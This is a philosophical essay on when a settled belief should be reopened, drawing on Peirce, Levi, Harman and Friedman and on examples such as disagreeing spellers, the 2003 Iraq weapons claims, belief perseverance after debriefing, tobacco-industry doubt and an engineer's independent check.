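A record of past errors applies equally to every belief in a class, but a disagreement concerns one belief in particular. Peirce said that a theory's author ought to doubt it when careful critics reject it, and he did not require the critics to find a specific mistake. He therefore accepted that someone can have a reason to doubt a theory without knowing what is wrong with it.

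Elgin, in *Persistent disagreement*, explains when this kind of reason is a good one. Mark, for example, need not worry about Maeve's disagreement if he can see that she has made a simple logical error. But Fred, who is sure that the word is spelled "ignomineous", should hesitate when George, who spells equally well, is just as sure that it is spelled "ignominious".

Suppose Fred and George each spell 95 per cent of hard words correctly, and they disagree about a word for which one of their two spellings is correct. Before George spoke, Fred could be 95 per cent confident. But Fred being right and George wrong is exactly as likely as the reverse (0.95 × 0.05 in each case), so Fred's confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If three such spellers had independently agreed on the other spelling, the odds against Fred would be 361 to 1. If all three had copied it from the same website, they would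 count as only one speller.

The same reasoning applies to the genealogist, who starts out 99 per cent sure that her great-grandfather came from Cork.

| What she learns | Chance that Cork is right |
|---|---|
| Her tree of 100 entries contains at least one error | 98.4% |
| Her only source was an index that gets one entry in five wrong | 80% |
| Her cousin, who is just as reliable and worked separately, says Dublin | 50% |

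Philosophers disagree about whether people should always give way like this. Kelly (2006) quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that if he had no more reason to suspect error in someone who disagreed with him than in himself, he had to become neutral for the time being. Kelly disagrees. Suppose two people have the same evidence and only one of them has assessed it correctly. Kelly thinks that the evidence still supports her view, and that the other person's mistake does not automatically cancel this support. But both people will think they got it right, as Fred certainly would, even though he is wrong.

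Sidgwick's rule is harder to accept in politics or philosophy, where able and well-informed people have disagreed for centuries. It would require them to give up most of their views on these subjects. Its defenders would also have to become neutral about the rule itself, since equally able philosophers reject it. Like the argument from past error, the rule becomes hard to defend when people apply it to all their beliefs at once.

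Peirce limited his advice to critics who are disciplined, candid and careful. The genealogist therefore has to decide whether her cousin qualifies, and she can't fairly rule him out just for thinking the answer is Dublin. She can check how often he has been right about other ancestors and whether he consulted the registers. But first she has to take seriously that he may be as good a judge as she is. In 1877, in a passage quoted by Hildebrand, Peirce called the thought that another man's opinion may be equivalent to one's own "a distinctly new step, and a highly important one".

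Levi's theory gives less guidance on disagreement. He held that the cousins can always retreat to the beliefs they share, but he expressly did not claim that doing so is always, or even sometimes, justified. If the genealogist is certain of Cork, her cousin's answer only convinces her that he has made a mistake. On Levi's account, his answer forces her to reconsider only if she had already decided to accept what he tells her, as the technician had with her thermometer. His answer then contradicts her corpus, and she has to give something up.

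### When a bad record is reason enough

The unreliable index gives the genealogist a better reason to reopen the Cork entry than the fact that family trees usually contain mistakes. One difference is that the index covers a narrower class of beliefs, and several philosophers prefer narrow versions of the argument from past error. Shech (2019), in *Historical Inductions Meet the Material Theory*, rejects the versions that cover all of science but allows a local one for some medical studies. Norton reports that Shech looked for something that scientists of all periods have in common, such as their methods or ways of explaining things, and found nothing strong enough to support a general conclusion. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* argues that the general version commits a statistical error.

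But a broad class can still give good reason for doubt. If nine out of ten family stories about noble ancestors are false, any family with such a story has reason to doubt it. If the genealogist finds that two of the three entries she made on a Tuesday were wrong, the class is narrow, but she has no reason to distrust a fourth Tuesday entry unless something about Tuesdays, such as a noisy library, causes mistakes. The index is different because its compiler had trouble reading old handwriting, which could easily have affected the Cork entry.

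The index also gives her something to check, the original register, whereas the general unreliability of family trees does not suggest where to start. This fits Peirce's idea that real doubt leads to inquiry, but a reason for doubt need not come with something to check. Suppose a doctor learns that a blood test is wrong one time in five and that no better test exists. She has nothing to check, but she should stop treating the results as settled. A person can also have something to check without any reason for doubt, since the genealogist could reread the Cork register at any time.

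The error rate among beliefs formed in the same way and on no better evidence matters more. Suppose the genealogist also has a letter from her great-grandfather that is fifty times as likely to exist if he came from Cork than if he did not. The index alone gave her odds of 4 to 1, and the letter raises them to 200 to 1, or 99.5 per cent, so the poor quality of the index hardly matters.

The error rate also has to be high enough to affect what she does. An 80 per cent chance of being right is good enough for a story at a family lunch but not for a claim to an estate, so the same evidence may lead her to reopen the question in one case and leave it alone in the other. This is hard to reconcile with Levi's view that a full belief has probability 1 whatever is at stake. It fits better with the cautious insurance customer in Peirce's early drafts.

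By this standard, a physicist who accepts Stanford's history has reason to doubt that all current theories will last and to support funding the search for rivals. She has reason to reopen a particular theory only if it is supported mainly by the elimination of rivals that people have thought of, and if theories supported that way have failed often enough to matter for her work. Mizrahi's samples do not show how often such theories fail, because they mix theories of every kind. The physicist would need a count of failures among theories that scientists had accepted mainly by elimination.

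## Does the limit protect beliefs that ought to be doubted?

A physicist who counts failed theories is at least looking for reasons to doubt. Many people never look, and a rule against reopening settled beliefs without a reason seems to let them keep theirs unexamined.

Suppose a man grew up in a village where everybody believes that the people across the river poisoned the well in 1840. His schoolmaster told him so, and his parents agreed. He will not rent a field or buy a horse from anyone on the far bank, and in forty years nothing has disturbed his belief. If only felt doubt can reopen a belief, he never has to reconsider this one, and the less he notices, the less likely he is to doubt it. Peirce's limit on doubt would then favour complacent people and anyone who indoctrinated others thoroughly.

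The objection succeeds against a rule that uses the causal or behavioural reading of real doubt. Nothing has unsettled the villager and he behaves as he always did, so on both readings he has no real doubt and should carry on. On the normative reading, a good reason to doubt counts even if the person ignores it. This answers the objection for people who have such reasons, but the villager may never have had one.

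### Certain about the weapons

The American officials who were sure before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction did encounter reasons to doubt it. According to Olsson, their certainty made further inspections seem pointless.

United Nations inspectors searched hundreds of sites in Iraq between late November 2002 and mid-March 2003 and found no stockpiles. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The officials had some grounds for their belief, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed earlier inspectors. But the forgery removed support for it, just as the physician's unreported trials did in Peirce's cholera example. On the normative reading, the officials had positive reasons to doubt, whether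 or not they felt any doubt.

The surer the officials were beforehand, the less the empty searches should have changed their minds. Suppose that, if the weapons existed, each of ten searches had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding some. All ten would then fail only about 3 per cent of the time. Someone who began 90 per cent sure of the weapons should drop to about 20 per cent, and someone who began 99 per cent sure to about 74 per cent. Real searches are less independent, so the true effect would be smaller. But someone who gave the weapons a probability of 1 would stay at 1 after every failed search and conclude that the Iraqis had hidden them well.

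Levi did allow a person to reopen a full belief in order to give a promising rival a hearing. In this case, Saddam Hussein might have got rid of his weapons in the 1990s and stayed vague about it to deter Iran, which is roughly what American investigators concluded in 2004. This would have explained both the empty sites and his evasiveness. On Levi's theory, however, an inquirer uses his own values to decide whether a better explanation is worth the information he would give up. An official who found nothing puzzling about the empty sites had no inducement to listen, and Levi's theory supplies no standard for saying that he should have been puzzled.

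Levi's other reply is that the officials owed other people a justification, even if they owed themselves none. Because the officials were certain that the weapons existed, they didn't need further inspections to find out. But other governments were in doubt, and a discovery would have persuaded them. So even someone certain of the weapons had a reason to let the inspectors continue, though he might have thought the delay too harmful.

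People can fulfil a duty to persuade others without doubting their own beliefs. A barrister can prepare a strong case without wondering whether her client is guilty, and an official can select evidence in the same way. The duty helps mainly because it gives the evidence to people who are not certain. It also requires an audience that can demand a justification. The people who could demand one from the villager live across the river, and he does not talk to them. Philip Kitcher, one of the contributors whose work Olsson introduces, argues that Levi's approach needs to be extended to account for how social factors change what people believe.

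Mark Kaplan argues that whether someone knows a thing can depend on what is at stake if she acts on it. On that view, an official might know about the weapons well enough to plan for them in a budget, but not well enough to start a war. Levi disagreed because he thought a person should use one standard of serious possibility for every purpose. The weapons case favours Kaplan, because the evidence that made it reasonable to stop asking about the weapons in an office in 2001 was a poor reason to stop asking in March 2003, when the next step was an invasion.

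### Why Peirce expected obstinacy to fail

Peirce's answer to dogmatism in *The Fixation of Belief* was mostly a prediction that it would fail. He was gentle with people who practise tenacity. If a man could go through life keeping out of view everything that might change his opinions, Peirce wrote, "I do not see what can be said against his doing so". Calling him irrational would only mean that his method of settling belief is not ours. But Peirce thought the man would not succeed, because people are social. He will find that others think differently, and "in some saner moment" it will occur to him that their opinions are quite as good as his own.

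Authority lasts longer, since a state can keep contrary opinions away from people who could not do so by themselves. Peirce expected it to fail too, at least for a few people. No institution can regulate opinions on every subject, and some people notice that other countries and ages have believed different things and see that they hold their own beliefs only by accident of upbringing. When Peirce revised the essay in 1893, he added a description of how this happens to a whole society. Trade shifts to new routes, questions come up that the founders never ruled on, and a suspicion spreads "like a train of gunpowder" that the official doctrines began as somebody's whim.

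The prediction depends on how strong the social impulse is. Hildebrand remarks that Peirce needed much more evidence if he meant the prediction as a claim about human nature, and suggests reading it as a hope. The villager already knows that the people across the river deny poisoning the well, but he thinks that is what poisoners would say.

Morgan's *What is, according to Peirce, the method of science?* sets out a more drastic objection, raised by the historian of philosophy Murray Murphey. If a single authority governed the whole world, there would be no foreigners with other opinions, so nobody would have the experience that is supposed to break authority's hold. Cheryl Misak adds that the psychological principle behind Peirce's argument is false. Someone who has worked carefully through a sum need not doubt her answer just because a friend got a different one. An authority can also teach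 that whatever contradicts its teaching is false, and people who accept this can dismiss any disagreement they meet.

Misak nevertheless thinks Peirce was right that these methods cannot settle *belief*. On her view, a genuine belief has to be sensitive to evidence. Tenacity and authority aim to produce a state of mind chosen in advance and to keep it whatever the evidence, so any state they may settle is not a belief. This would also answer the dogmatism objection, because a rule that protects settled beliefs would not protect such a state.

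Morgan considers the reply that a belief is simply an attitude towards a proposition. On this view, a man who still thinks all grass is green after seeing blue grass has formed his opinion badly, but it is still his opinion, and the same is true of someone who has been brainwashed. Morgan answers with the pragmatist account of belief. To believe that a piece of clay is soft is to expect it to change shape when squeezed, and this expectation can turn out to be wrong. If someone squeezed the clay, felt it stay rigid and did not change his expectations at all, it would be hard to say what his belief that it was soft amounted to.

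Misak needs more than the claim that beliefs *ought* to respond to evidence. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, distinguishes it from the descriptive claim Misak needs, that a state is not a belief unless it responds to evidence in the appropriate way. Even if the descriptive claim is true, it excludes very few dogmatists. The officials gave up their belief after the invasion, so it did respond to evidence, though much too late. The villager might change his mind if he saw a doctor's report from 1840 that blamed a leaking cesspit, but he has never seen or looked for such evidence. Misak's answer therefore removes the protection only from people whom no evidence could move, who are fewer than those whom no evidence has reached.

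Peirce's 1877 essay has a further difficulty if its argument is only about what people find settling. Aikin and Talisse report Israel Scheffler's objection that science does not give the "great peace of mind" that tenacity does. If inquiry aims only to escape the irritation of doubt, the obstinate man has chosen better than the scientist, whose opinions are always subject to revision. *Peirce, Psychologism, And the Doubt-Belief Theory of Inquiry* (Kasser, 1999) describes a related view, held by many scholars, that Peirce came to reject his doubt-belief theory because its claims about irritating doubt and calm belief turned a question of logic into one of psychology.

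But the closing pages of *The Fixation of Belief* contain moral claims as well as psychology. Peirce asks readers to weigh the comforts of the other methods against their wish for opinions that agree with the facts. He says that habit sometimes makes people hold on to old beliefs after they can see that these have no sound basis, and that they "ought to allow reflection full weight". He calls it "quite as immoral as it is disadvantageous" to avoid looking into the support of a belief for fear that it may turn out rotten. By this standard, the friend who begged Peirce not to read a newspaper in case it changed his mind gave bad advice, and an official who sends inspectors home because he is afraid of what they may not find also does wrong. The criticism does not apply to the villager, who is not afraid to look and has simply never thought of it.

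### Reviewing where beliefs came from

Peirce's 1893 revision bears on the villager's case. In a passage printed in the *Collected Papers* as a note to the paragraph on merely writing down a question (CP 5.376), he grants that many of our opinions probably contain some falsity, though they remain our opinions as long as we cannot identify the mistaken ones. But he thinks it "wholesome enough" to make a general review of the causes of our beliefs. We will find that we took most of these beliefs on trust when we were too young to tell the credible from the incredible, and these reflections "may awaken real doubts about some of our positions". If they awaken none, he thinks further inquiry would be a farce.

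If the review shows that people took most of their beliefs on trust, that cannot itself be a reason to doubt each of them, because it would apply almost as widely as the thought that one may be wrong. Peirce says that the review may awaken doubts about *some* beliefs, and the villager's case suggests which. He took it on trust from the same schoolmaster that the earth is round and that the neighbours poisoned the well. When he traces these beliefs back, he finds that the schoolmaster got the first from books whose claims navigators rely on every day, and the second from a pamphlet whose writer was suing for land on the far bank and so had a motive to invent it.

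Reviewing where the story came from does not break the rule against reopening a settled belief without a reason, because the villager can go on believing the story while he checks, as a carpenter can check her tape measure without distrusting it. If he traces the story to the pamphlet, he has a positive reason to doubt it, and if he traces it to a magistrate's careful report, his belief is better supported than before.

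Peirce does not say that anyone must carry out such a review, and "wholesome enough" is faint praise. A complacent man can agree that a review would be good for him and never begin one. Someone could still blame him for this, because Peirce held that people can shape their habits of thought through self-control, and a man who never asks where his opinions come from has neglected one of those habits. Peirce also expected that admitting some of our opinions are probably false would make us "modest and eager to learn" from those who disagree with us. This admission gives the villager no reason yet to single out his opinion about the well, but it does give him a reason to listen to the people across the river.

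### When nobody remembers the reasons

People often cannot review the grounds for a belief because they no longer remember them. Hardly anyone can say how they learned that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. If people had to give up every belief whose grounds they could not produce, they would lose most of what they know about geography, history and their own childhoods.

Gilbert Harman argued against that demand in *Change in View* (1986) by comparing two principles. Under the first, people should stop believing something whenever they do not associate it with an adequate justification. Under the second, they should stop only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Harman rejected the first because people do not keep track of their justifications and lack the memory and attention to do so. Storing the grounds of every belief, and the grounds of those grounds,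 would fill the mind with clutter, so he thought it better to reach a conclusion, keep it and forget the argument.

In his example, a student named Karen reads in an aptitude test report that she is good at science and music but has little talent for history. This surprises her, because she has done well in history and badly in music. She decides that the history course must have been easy and that she was lazy about music, and she changes her plans. Days later she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. The first principle would require Karen to trace and retract everything she had concluded from the report, while the second lets her keep a conclusion until she realises that she has no good reason for it.

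This is close to the exemption that Peirce and Levi gave to settled beliefs. Harman's rule for dropping a belief gives an important kind of positive reason for doing so, the discovery that one's grounds are bad. The rule is also quite demanding, because it requires the villager to give up his story about the well once he learns about the pamphlet, even if nobody produces evidence that the neighbours were innocent.

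In "Conservatism in Epistemology" (1994), David Christensen attacked the conservative side of such views, denying that merely believing something gives a person any justification for continuing to believe it. If a friend tosses a fair coin and covers it, and a man finds himself convinced that it landed heads, his conviction gives him no reason to think heads more likely than tails. Someone else with the same evidence and no opinion should not become more confident of heads because of the man's conviction, and neither should he.

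It is reasonable to go on believing that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal after forgetting the evidence for it. This seems to count against Christensen, but the belief still has support, because a person has good reason to think that she learned such things from teachers and atlases, and that these sources are usually right. The man with the coin has no such support, because he knows that nobody can see through a hand. When the villager considers how people form beliefs about old quarrels with their neighbours, he finds much less reason to trust those beliefs than he has to trust beliefs about capitals.

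Harman could answer that limited creatures need a policy, and that keeping beliefs by default takes less effort than assessing each one. Christensen can accept this, because saving effort is a reason not to investigate but does not make the belief about the well any more likely to be true. His objection therefore applies to the claim that our current beliefs have a presumption in their favour. It is much weaker against Levi, who never said that holding a belief justifies it, only that its owner does not need to justify it to herself. The exemption is then a rule about where to direct effort, and a person who has effort to spare, or a great deal at stake, cannot use it as evidence.

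### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Harman's rule assumes, as Peirce did of his readers in 1877, that people can drop a belief when they find out that their grounds for it are bad.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested this with 60 high school girls and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, believing that the task measured their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters falsely told some that they had recognised 24 of the 25 genuine notes, and others that they had recognised only 10. Afterwards the experimenters explained that they had assigned the scores at random in advance, so the scores had nothing to do with performance.

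Participants who had received high scores went on rating their ability and their chances of future success higher than low scorers did, although both groups should have gone back to their earlier opinions of themselves. In the second experiment, other students watched the test and overheard the explanation, and their opinions of the participants persisted too.

Harman thought the participants in this research did not realise what they were doing. A student who hears that she scored 24 may think of the friends who confide in her and conclude that she has always understood people. When the experimenter withdraws the score, she still counts those friends as evidence, and does not notice that she only thought of them because of the score. This is plausible, but Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, mention another possibility, that people who have just learned that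 an experimenter deceived them may suspect that the explanation is a further trick.

On the behavioural reading, a student who agrees that her score was random but still expects to do well next time has no real doubt about her talent. She has only admitted in words that the belief is doubtful. On the normative reading, she has a very good reason to doubt her talent. A rule that required her to feel doubt before reopening the belief would let her keep it when she ought to change her mind.

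Later experiments on other kinds of false belief have mostly found that a plain retraction is not enough. According to Greenspan and Loftus, nearly 40 per cent of the children in one experiment still strongly endorsed a false memory, of choking on a sweet or being abducted by aliens, after the researchers had told them the truth. Miketta found that the effects of threatening people's self-esteem lasted a day or longer after debriefing. The low mood that followed exclusion from an online ball game lasted several hours, even with the supposedly most effective kind of explanation, although a mood can linger without a false belief.

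Some results are more encouraging. In another study that Greenspan and Loftus describe, psychologists led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that never happened. After debriefing, more than half of those who had formed the memory retracted it. Another 38 per cent still had the images but trusted them less, and only one person still remembered the ride and believed it had happened. One participant said that his father must be right that there was no ride, though he could still picture the balloon. A person can therefore stop relying on something that still feels true, as a rule about reopening beliefs would require.

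The content of a debriefing makes a large difference to whether false beliefs survive it. Ross and colleagues found that the false self-perceptions generally disappeared when the experimenters also described how impressions tend to survive the loss of their evidence. Greenspan and Loftus showed people a film in which a thief steals a wallet and a woman in a grey jacket shouts at a man, then used leading questions to suggest that the thief had taken a camera and that the jacket was red. In their first study, with 373 participants, some people still gave the false answers about a week after an ordinary debriefing. In the second, with 439, the effect vanished when the debriefing named the false details.

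The film experiment fits Peirce's view that a doubt must be about something specific. A warning that some of the questions had been misleading would apply to every detail of the film, whereas the statement that the jacket was not red applies to one. The 1975 result supports his later note about reviewing the causes of our beliefs, since the students needed to learn both that the score was false and how they had come to think well of themselves. In both cases, the participants would not have worked out the remedy alone and needed someone who knew where the error was to tell them.

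### Doubt without a good reason

People can also doubt too much. A man with a compulsion to check turns off the gas, looks at the tap, gets into bed and is up again two minutes later to look at the tap. His doubt comes unbidden, interrupts his evening and drives him to investigate, so it is real by every mark except that he has no good reason for it. He may even say, correctly, that he knows the gas is off, and still go on doubting. This is the reverse of the debriefed student's case, in which the belief continued after the student admitted a doubt.

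Peirce's model misdescribes what happens next, because inquiry is supposed to end doubt by producing a belief, but the more this man checks, the less sure he feels. The Dutch psychologists Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt reproduced part of this effect in 2003 with healthy volunteers, who repeatedly checked a gas stove on a computer screen. Their memory of the last check remained about as accurate as before, but it became less vivid and they trusted it less. Therapists usually treat compulsive checking by helping the patient leave the tap alone until the anxiety subsides, so his doubt ends because he has stopped inquiring.

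In 1877 Peirce invited anybody with a living doubt about the scientific method to consider it. As general advice, this would be bad for the man who keeps checking the gas tap. On the causal and behavioural readings, he is right to get up again. On the normative reading, he perhaps had a good reason to look once, but he has none to look a sixth time, because he has learned nothing since the fifth. The rule cannot remove his doubt, but it implies that the doubt is not a reason to check again.

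Other people can also supply groundless doubts on purpose. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men in hospital with lung cancer to 649 similar men with other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, against 27 of the others. In January 1954 American cigarette makers published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on one, and that the statistics against smoking could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to pay for research. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memorandum, "Doubt is our product".

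Hildebrand worried that doubt created to protect a favoured theory might come to rival the doubt that experience produces, and that worry applies here on a much larger scale. The smokers' doubts were genuine on the causal reading, since a specific outside event produced them. They also affected conduct, because a man about to give up cigarettes could put it off. His doubt differs from one that a new medical finding might have caused only in the quality of the reason behind it.

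The advertisement gave a poor reason for doubt, but the result did not look like a paper doubt. If it had said only that scientists can be wrong, it would have persuaded few people. Instead it mentioned other causes and disagreement among experts, which a careful reader ought to consider. Most of this was general. Almost any disease has several possible causes, and a critic can say of almost any statistical link that something else may explain it. To challenge Doll and Hill's figures in particular, a critic had to identify what else differed between their two groups of men. The appeal to divided experts was more specific, and a smoker with no medical training had little choice but to rely on somebody else's word.

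The question was whose word to take. Reviewing causes, as Peirce does, is as useful for doubts as for beliefs. The villager's certainty came from a man who wanted his neighbours' land. A smoker who asked where his uncertainty came from could have found the cigarette companies' names printed at the foot of the advertisement.

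## What is hypothetical doubt good for?

The smoker's doubt was real, since a hypothetical doubt would not have kept anyone smoking. Peirce still found uses for hypothetical doubt, first in science and later in philosophy.

### Hesitating on purpose

In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), Peirce describes waiting in a railway station, where he reads the advertisements on the walls and compares trains and routes he never expects to take, "merely fancying myself to be in a state of hesitancy" because he is bored. He writes that such feigned hesitancy, whether for amusement or for a lofty purpose, plays a great part in scientific inquiry (CP 5.394). However a doubt begins, it sets the mind to work until we have decided how we would act in the circumstances that made us hesitate.

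Two months earlier Peirce had called discussion without a living doubt idle. The two remarks are consistent because the man in the station had no opinion about whether the northern or southern route was better, so he is not pretending to give up a belief, as Descartes did. He only pretends that he needs an answer, and by the end he has a new habit, since he now knows which train he would take if he ever had to make the journey. A chemist who works out how she would separate two metals that nobody has yet found together is doing the same thing.

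Feigned questions about settled matters can be useful too. In the same essay Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so that nothing ever presses on it. He asked whether it would be false to call that diamond soft. He admitted that the question seems foolish, but thought that in logic such questions bring principles "into sharper relief than real discussions ever could". In 1878 he answered that calling it soft would not be false, only an awkward way of arranging the facts.

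In "Issues of Pragmaticism" (1905), Peirce went back to the diamond and rejected that answer. He now held it to be a real fact about the diamond that it would have resisted a knife, even though no knife came near it. The foolish question had given him a positive reason to doubt his own account of what "hard" means, though he never doubted that diamonds are hard.

### A plan for attaining doubt

Peirce goes further in "Issues of Pragmaticism". His critical common-sensist starts from beliefs he cannot doubt but expects some of them to prove false. He does more than ask himself whether he doubts them. He "invents a plan for attaining to doubt", works it out in detail and puts it into practice, even if this takes "a solid month of hard work" (CP 5.451). He pronounces a belief indubitable only after doing this, and admits that it may still be false.

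A few pages earlier, Peirce had said that nobody can create a genuine doubt at will. But people can plan for things they cannot produce at will. A birdwatcher cannot decide to see a bittern, but she can get up at four and sit by the reeds. Peirce mocked Descartes for knowing roughly how long his doubt would last, but he could consistently allow his own critic a month, because the critic starts out believing and may reach the end of the month without having doubted anything.

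According to Hildebrand, who follows the philosopher Douglas Browning, the search that Peirce had in mind in 1905 relies mainly on logical analysis and on experiments in the imagination. A passage that Poggiani quotes, in which Peirce compares two habits, partly explains how imagining things could disturb a belief. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first may imagine getting dressed without thinking of either leg. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines one bursting out beside him, he will also imagine jumping back (CP 2.148). Beliefs operate in imagined cases much as they do in real ones, so people can use imagined cases to find out what they believe.

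Imagining a case can produce a real doubt. Suppose a landlord is sure that he treats all his tenants alike. He imagines the woman on the top floor asking for another week to pay, and finds himself agreeing. Then he imagines the man in the basement asking for the same thing, and finds himself refusing. Nothing has happened outside his head, but he now has a real doubt, because he did not choose the second reaction and it counts against his belief that he treats them alike.

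Browning concludes that in Peirce's later work real doubt moves from the beginning of philosophical inquiry to the middle. The philosopher begins by deliberately examining a belief, which may lead to a real doubt, and then inquires until a belief replaces the doubt. Hildebrand agrees, and asks how quickly science could progress if inquirers only waited for experience to bring them doubts. In an 1898 lecture, which Boyd and Heney quote, Peirce had compared science to walking on a bog, where the walker can say only that "this ground seems to hold for the present" and stays until it begins to give way (CP 5.589). The critic Peirce described in 1905 instead tests beliefs before experience gives him reason to doubt them.

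Susan Haack thinks this makes Peirce resemble Descartes more than he would have liked. As Hildebrand reports, she accepts the motive, which is that someone with reason to expect trouble may do better to look for it than to be surprised by it. But she asks how Peirce can still distinguish having a specific reason for doubt from having none.

Peirce can draw the distinction by separating reasons to search from reasons to doubt. The lawyer who wanted all twenty of the genealogist's certificates checked had little reason to doubt any one of them, but a mistake would have been expensive and checking was cheap. If the search had turned up a forged signature, that would have been a reason to doubt the certificate it was on. But if so little is enough to justify a search, Peirce cannot fault Descartes for looking for reasons to doubt when he had none. He can fault Descartes only for setting his beliefs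 aside before finding good reasons to doubt them.

### Supposing, testing and suspending

Someone who says she is doubting a belief "for the sake of argument" may be supposing it is false, testing it, or suspending it, but only suspending it reopens the belief.

Mathematicians often suppose things they know to be false. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a teacher supposes that there is one, multiplies together all the primes up to it and adds 1. None of those primes divides the result, so it must have a larger prime factor, which contradicts the supposition. The teacher believes the theorem throughout. Peirce remarked in 1878 that there is no objection to a contradiction in what follows from a false supposition, and this kind of proof depends on reaching one.

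Levi explained how such reasoning works for beliefs in general, most fully in *For the Sake of the Argument* (1996). To suppose something that her corpus rules out, a person works out what the corpus would become if she revised it to include the supposition, then asks what follows from this imagined corpus. Jones, who believes that Joe is married to Sue, can suppose that Joe never married and conclude that Bill would then not be Sue's father-in-law. His actual corpus stays the same, and he still sends Sue an anniversary card. Levi required a justification only for changing the corpus, so Jones can suppose whatever he likes without one.

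People can act on a supposition as well as reason from it. In a fire drill, office workers walk down the stairs and stand in the car park, but nobody rings home. Poggiani describes David Velleman's similar observation that people who yell at a referee on television don't yell louder when he fails to hear them. Their belief that he can't hear them limits how far they act on the pretence.

Testing a belief also requires setting it aside during the test. When the carpenter checks her tape measure against a steel rule, she cannot assume the tape is accurate, because she would then blame any mismatch on the rule. She still cuts by the tape, though, and would be surprised if it failed the check.

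| What she does with the belief | How she does it | Does she still cut by the tape? | What she needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposes it false | Works out how her shelves would look if the tape were 2 mm out | Yes | Nothing |
| Tests it | Lays the tape along a steel rule | Yes | A test worth the trouble |
| Suspends it | Hangs the tape on a nail until she knows | No | A positive reason |

A test can lead someone to suspend a belief without deciding to doubt it. Suppose the steel rule is a metre long and the tape gives 1,002 mm. She assumes that she let the tape slip, so she still relies on it and measures again. The second reading is also 1,002 mm, and so is a third, which she takes very slowly. She hasn't learned that the tape is wrong, since the rule could be worn at one end, but she won't cut by the tape until she finds out, so her belief that it is accurate is open again.

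She might have blamed the rule at each reading and gone back to sawing. If she would have done so whatever the tape showed, she was not testing her belief. A person who is very sure of a belief therefore does well to decide beforehand what result would make her stop relying on it, as the technician did with her handbook.

### Inquiring into what one already believes

Since 2019 philosophers have argued over whether the carpenter may do this. Jane Friedman, in "Inquiry and Belief" (2019), holds that nobody ought to inquire into a question while believing an answer to it. On her view, someone who inquires wonders or is curious about the question, and so treats it as open, whereas someone who believes an answer treats it as closed. Anyone who says "The shop shuts at five, and I wonder when it shuts" seems to be confused. A person who breaks Friedman's rule can comply with it by dropping either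 the question or the belief.

Peirce's early view agrees with hers, since in 1877 he held that inquiry ends when doubt does. But people often double-check things they already believe, which is a difficulty for both views. For example, a woman on her way to the airport may believe her passport is in her bag and still unzip the bag to look.

A defender of Friedman's rule could say that the woman lost her belief when she reached for the zip. That fits someone who is suddenly frightened, but not someone who looks while telling the driver to keep going, because without the belief she would ask him to slow down. A defender could also say that she is inquiring into a different question, such as whether she remembered correctly. But she presumably believes that she did, so she would be breaking the rule with that question instead.

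Other philosophers reject the rule. Arianna Falbo, in "Inquiring Minds Want to Improve" (2021), argues that inquiry aims to improve one's epistemic position, which can take more forms than getting an answer. Elise Woodard argues in "Why Double-Check?" (2022) that a person can rationally check something while knowing it, because checking can bring her things that knowledge alone does not, including certainty and resilience. For example, a witness who knows that she saw the accused on Tuesday can make her belief more resilient by checking her diary, so that a barrister will find it harder to talk her out of it.

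Bob Beddor argues in "Inquiry Beyond Knowledge" (2025) that if people can know things without being absolutely certain of them, then knowledge cannot be the goal of inquiry, because people who have it can still gain from inquiring further. He suggests that inquiry aims instead at making our degrees of confidence as good as possible.

That seems right about the passport, and it also shows where Friedman's rule is strongest. If believing means ruling out error completely, as full belief does for Levi, the woman has nothing to find out by looking. But most people who say they believe something would admit there is a small chance they are wrong, and would still plan their day around the belief. Belief of that kind leaves room for a check, and the larger the possible loss, the smaller the chance of error that makes a check worthwhile. Friedman's rule then applies to suspending a belief, which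 nobody can sensibly do while still holding it, but not to testing one.

### An engineer's second opinion

An engineer calculates that the steel beams of a footbridge must be 400 mm deep. She has designed dozens of footbridges and is certain of the figure. Her firm still has a colleague repeat the calculation from the original drawings without seeing her answer, and nobody may issue the design until the two figures agree.

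She has no real doubt about the beams by any of Peirce's marks. While her colleague works, she designs the columns on the assumption that the beams are 400 mm deep, and if asked for the figure she would give it without calling it provisional. The design stays in the office only because of the rule. She does think, however, that about one in 200 of her calculations contains a serious mistake.

Such a mistake could be of two kinds, which Levi's theory treats differently. If she slipped in the arithmetic, her beliefs about the loads and the span already commit her to a different figure from the one she wrote down. Levi holds that a person who falls short of her commitments through failures of memory or calculation ought to take steps to do better, and a check is such a step. She can have her sums redone without reopening any belief about the bridge.

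Or she may have started from a wrong load. She is sure she read it off the drawing, but she may have carried it over from her previous job. Boyd and Heney recount Peirce's 1868 example of a witness who thinks he saw something that he actually inferred. Reviewing her memories will not help the engineer, because a load she assumed and a load she read may feel the same to her now. So her colleague has to start from the drawings. If he copied the loads from her notes, he would be using the belief he was supposed to test.

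The value of the check depends on how good he is at it. Suppose he catches nine out of ten of her serious mistakes and wrongly disputes a correct figure in 2 per cent of cases.

| Situation | Chance that her figure contains a serious mistake |
|---|---|
| Before the check | 1 in 200 |
| He agrees, having worked from the drawings | About 1 in 2,000 |
| He agrees, but copied her loads and so catches only half her mistakes | About 1 in 400 |
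| He disagrees, having worked from the drawings | About 18 in 100 |

If a serious mistake would cost £2 million on average to put right, a check from the drawings saves about £9,000 per design (nine-tenths of £2 million, divided by 200), so it is worth buying at £4,000. For a bicycle shelter, where a mistake would cost £20,000, the saving is only £90, and the firm should accept her figure without a check. The case for checking depends on how often she errs, how much an error costs and how good the checker is, not on how certain she is about the beams.

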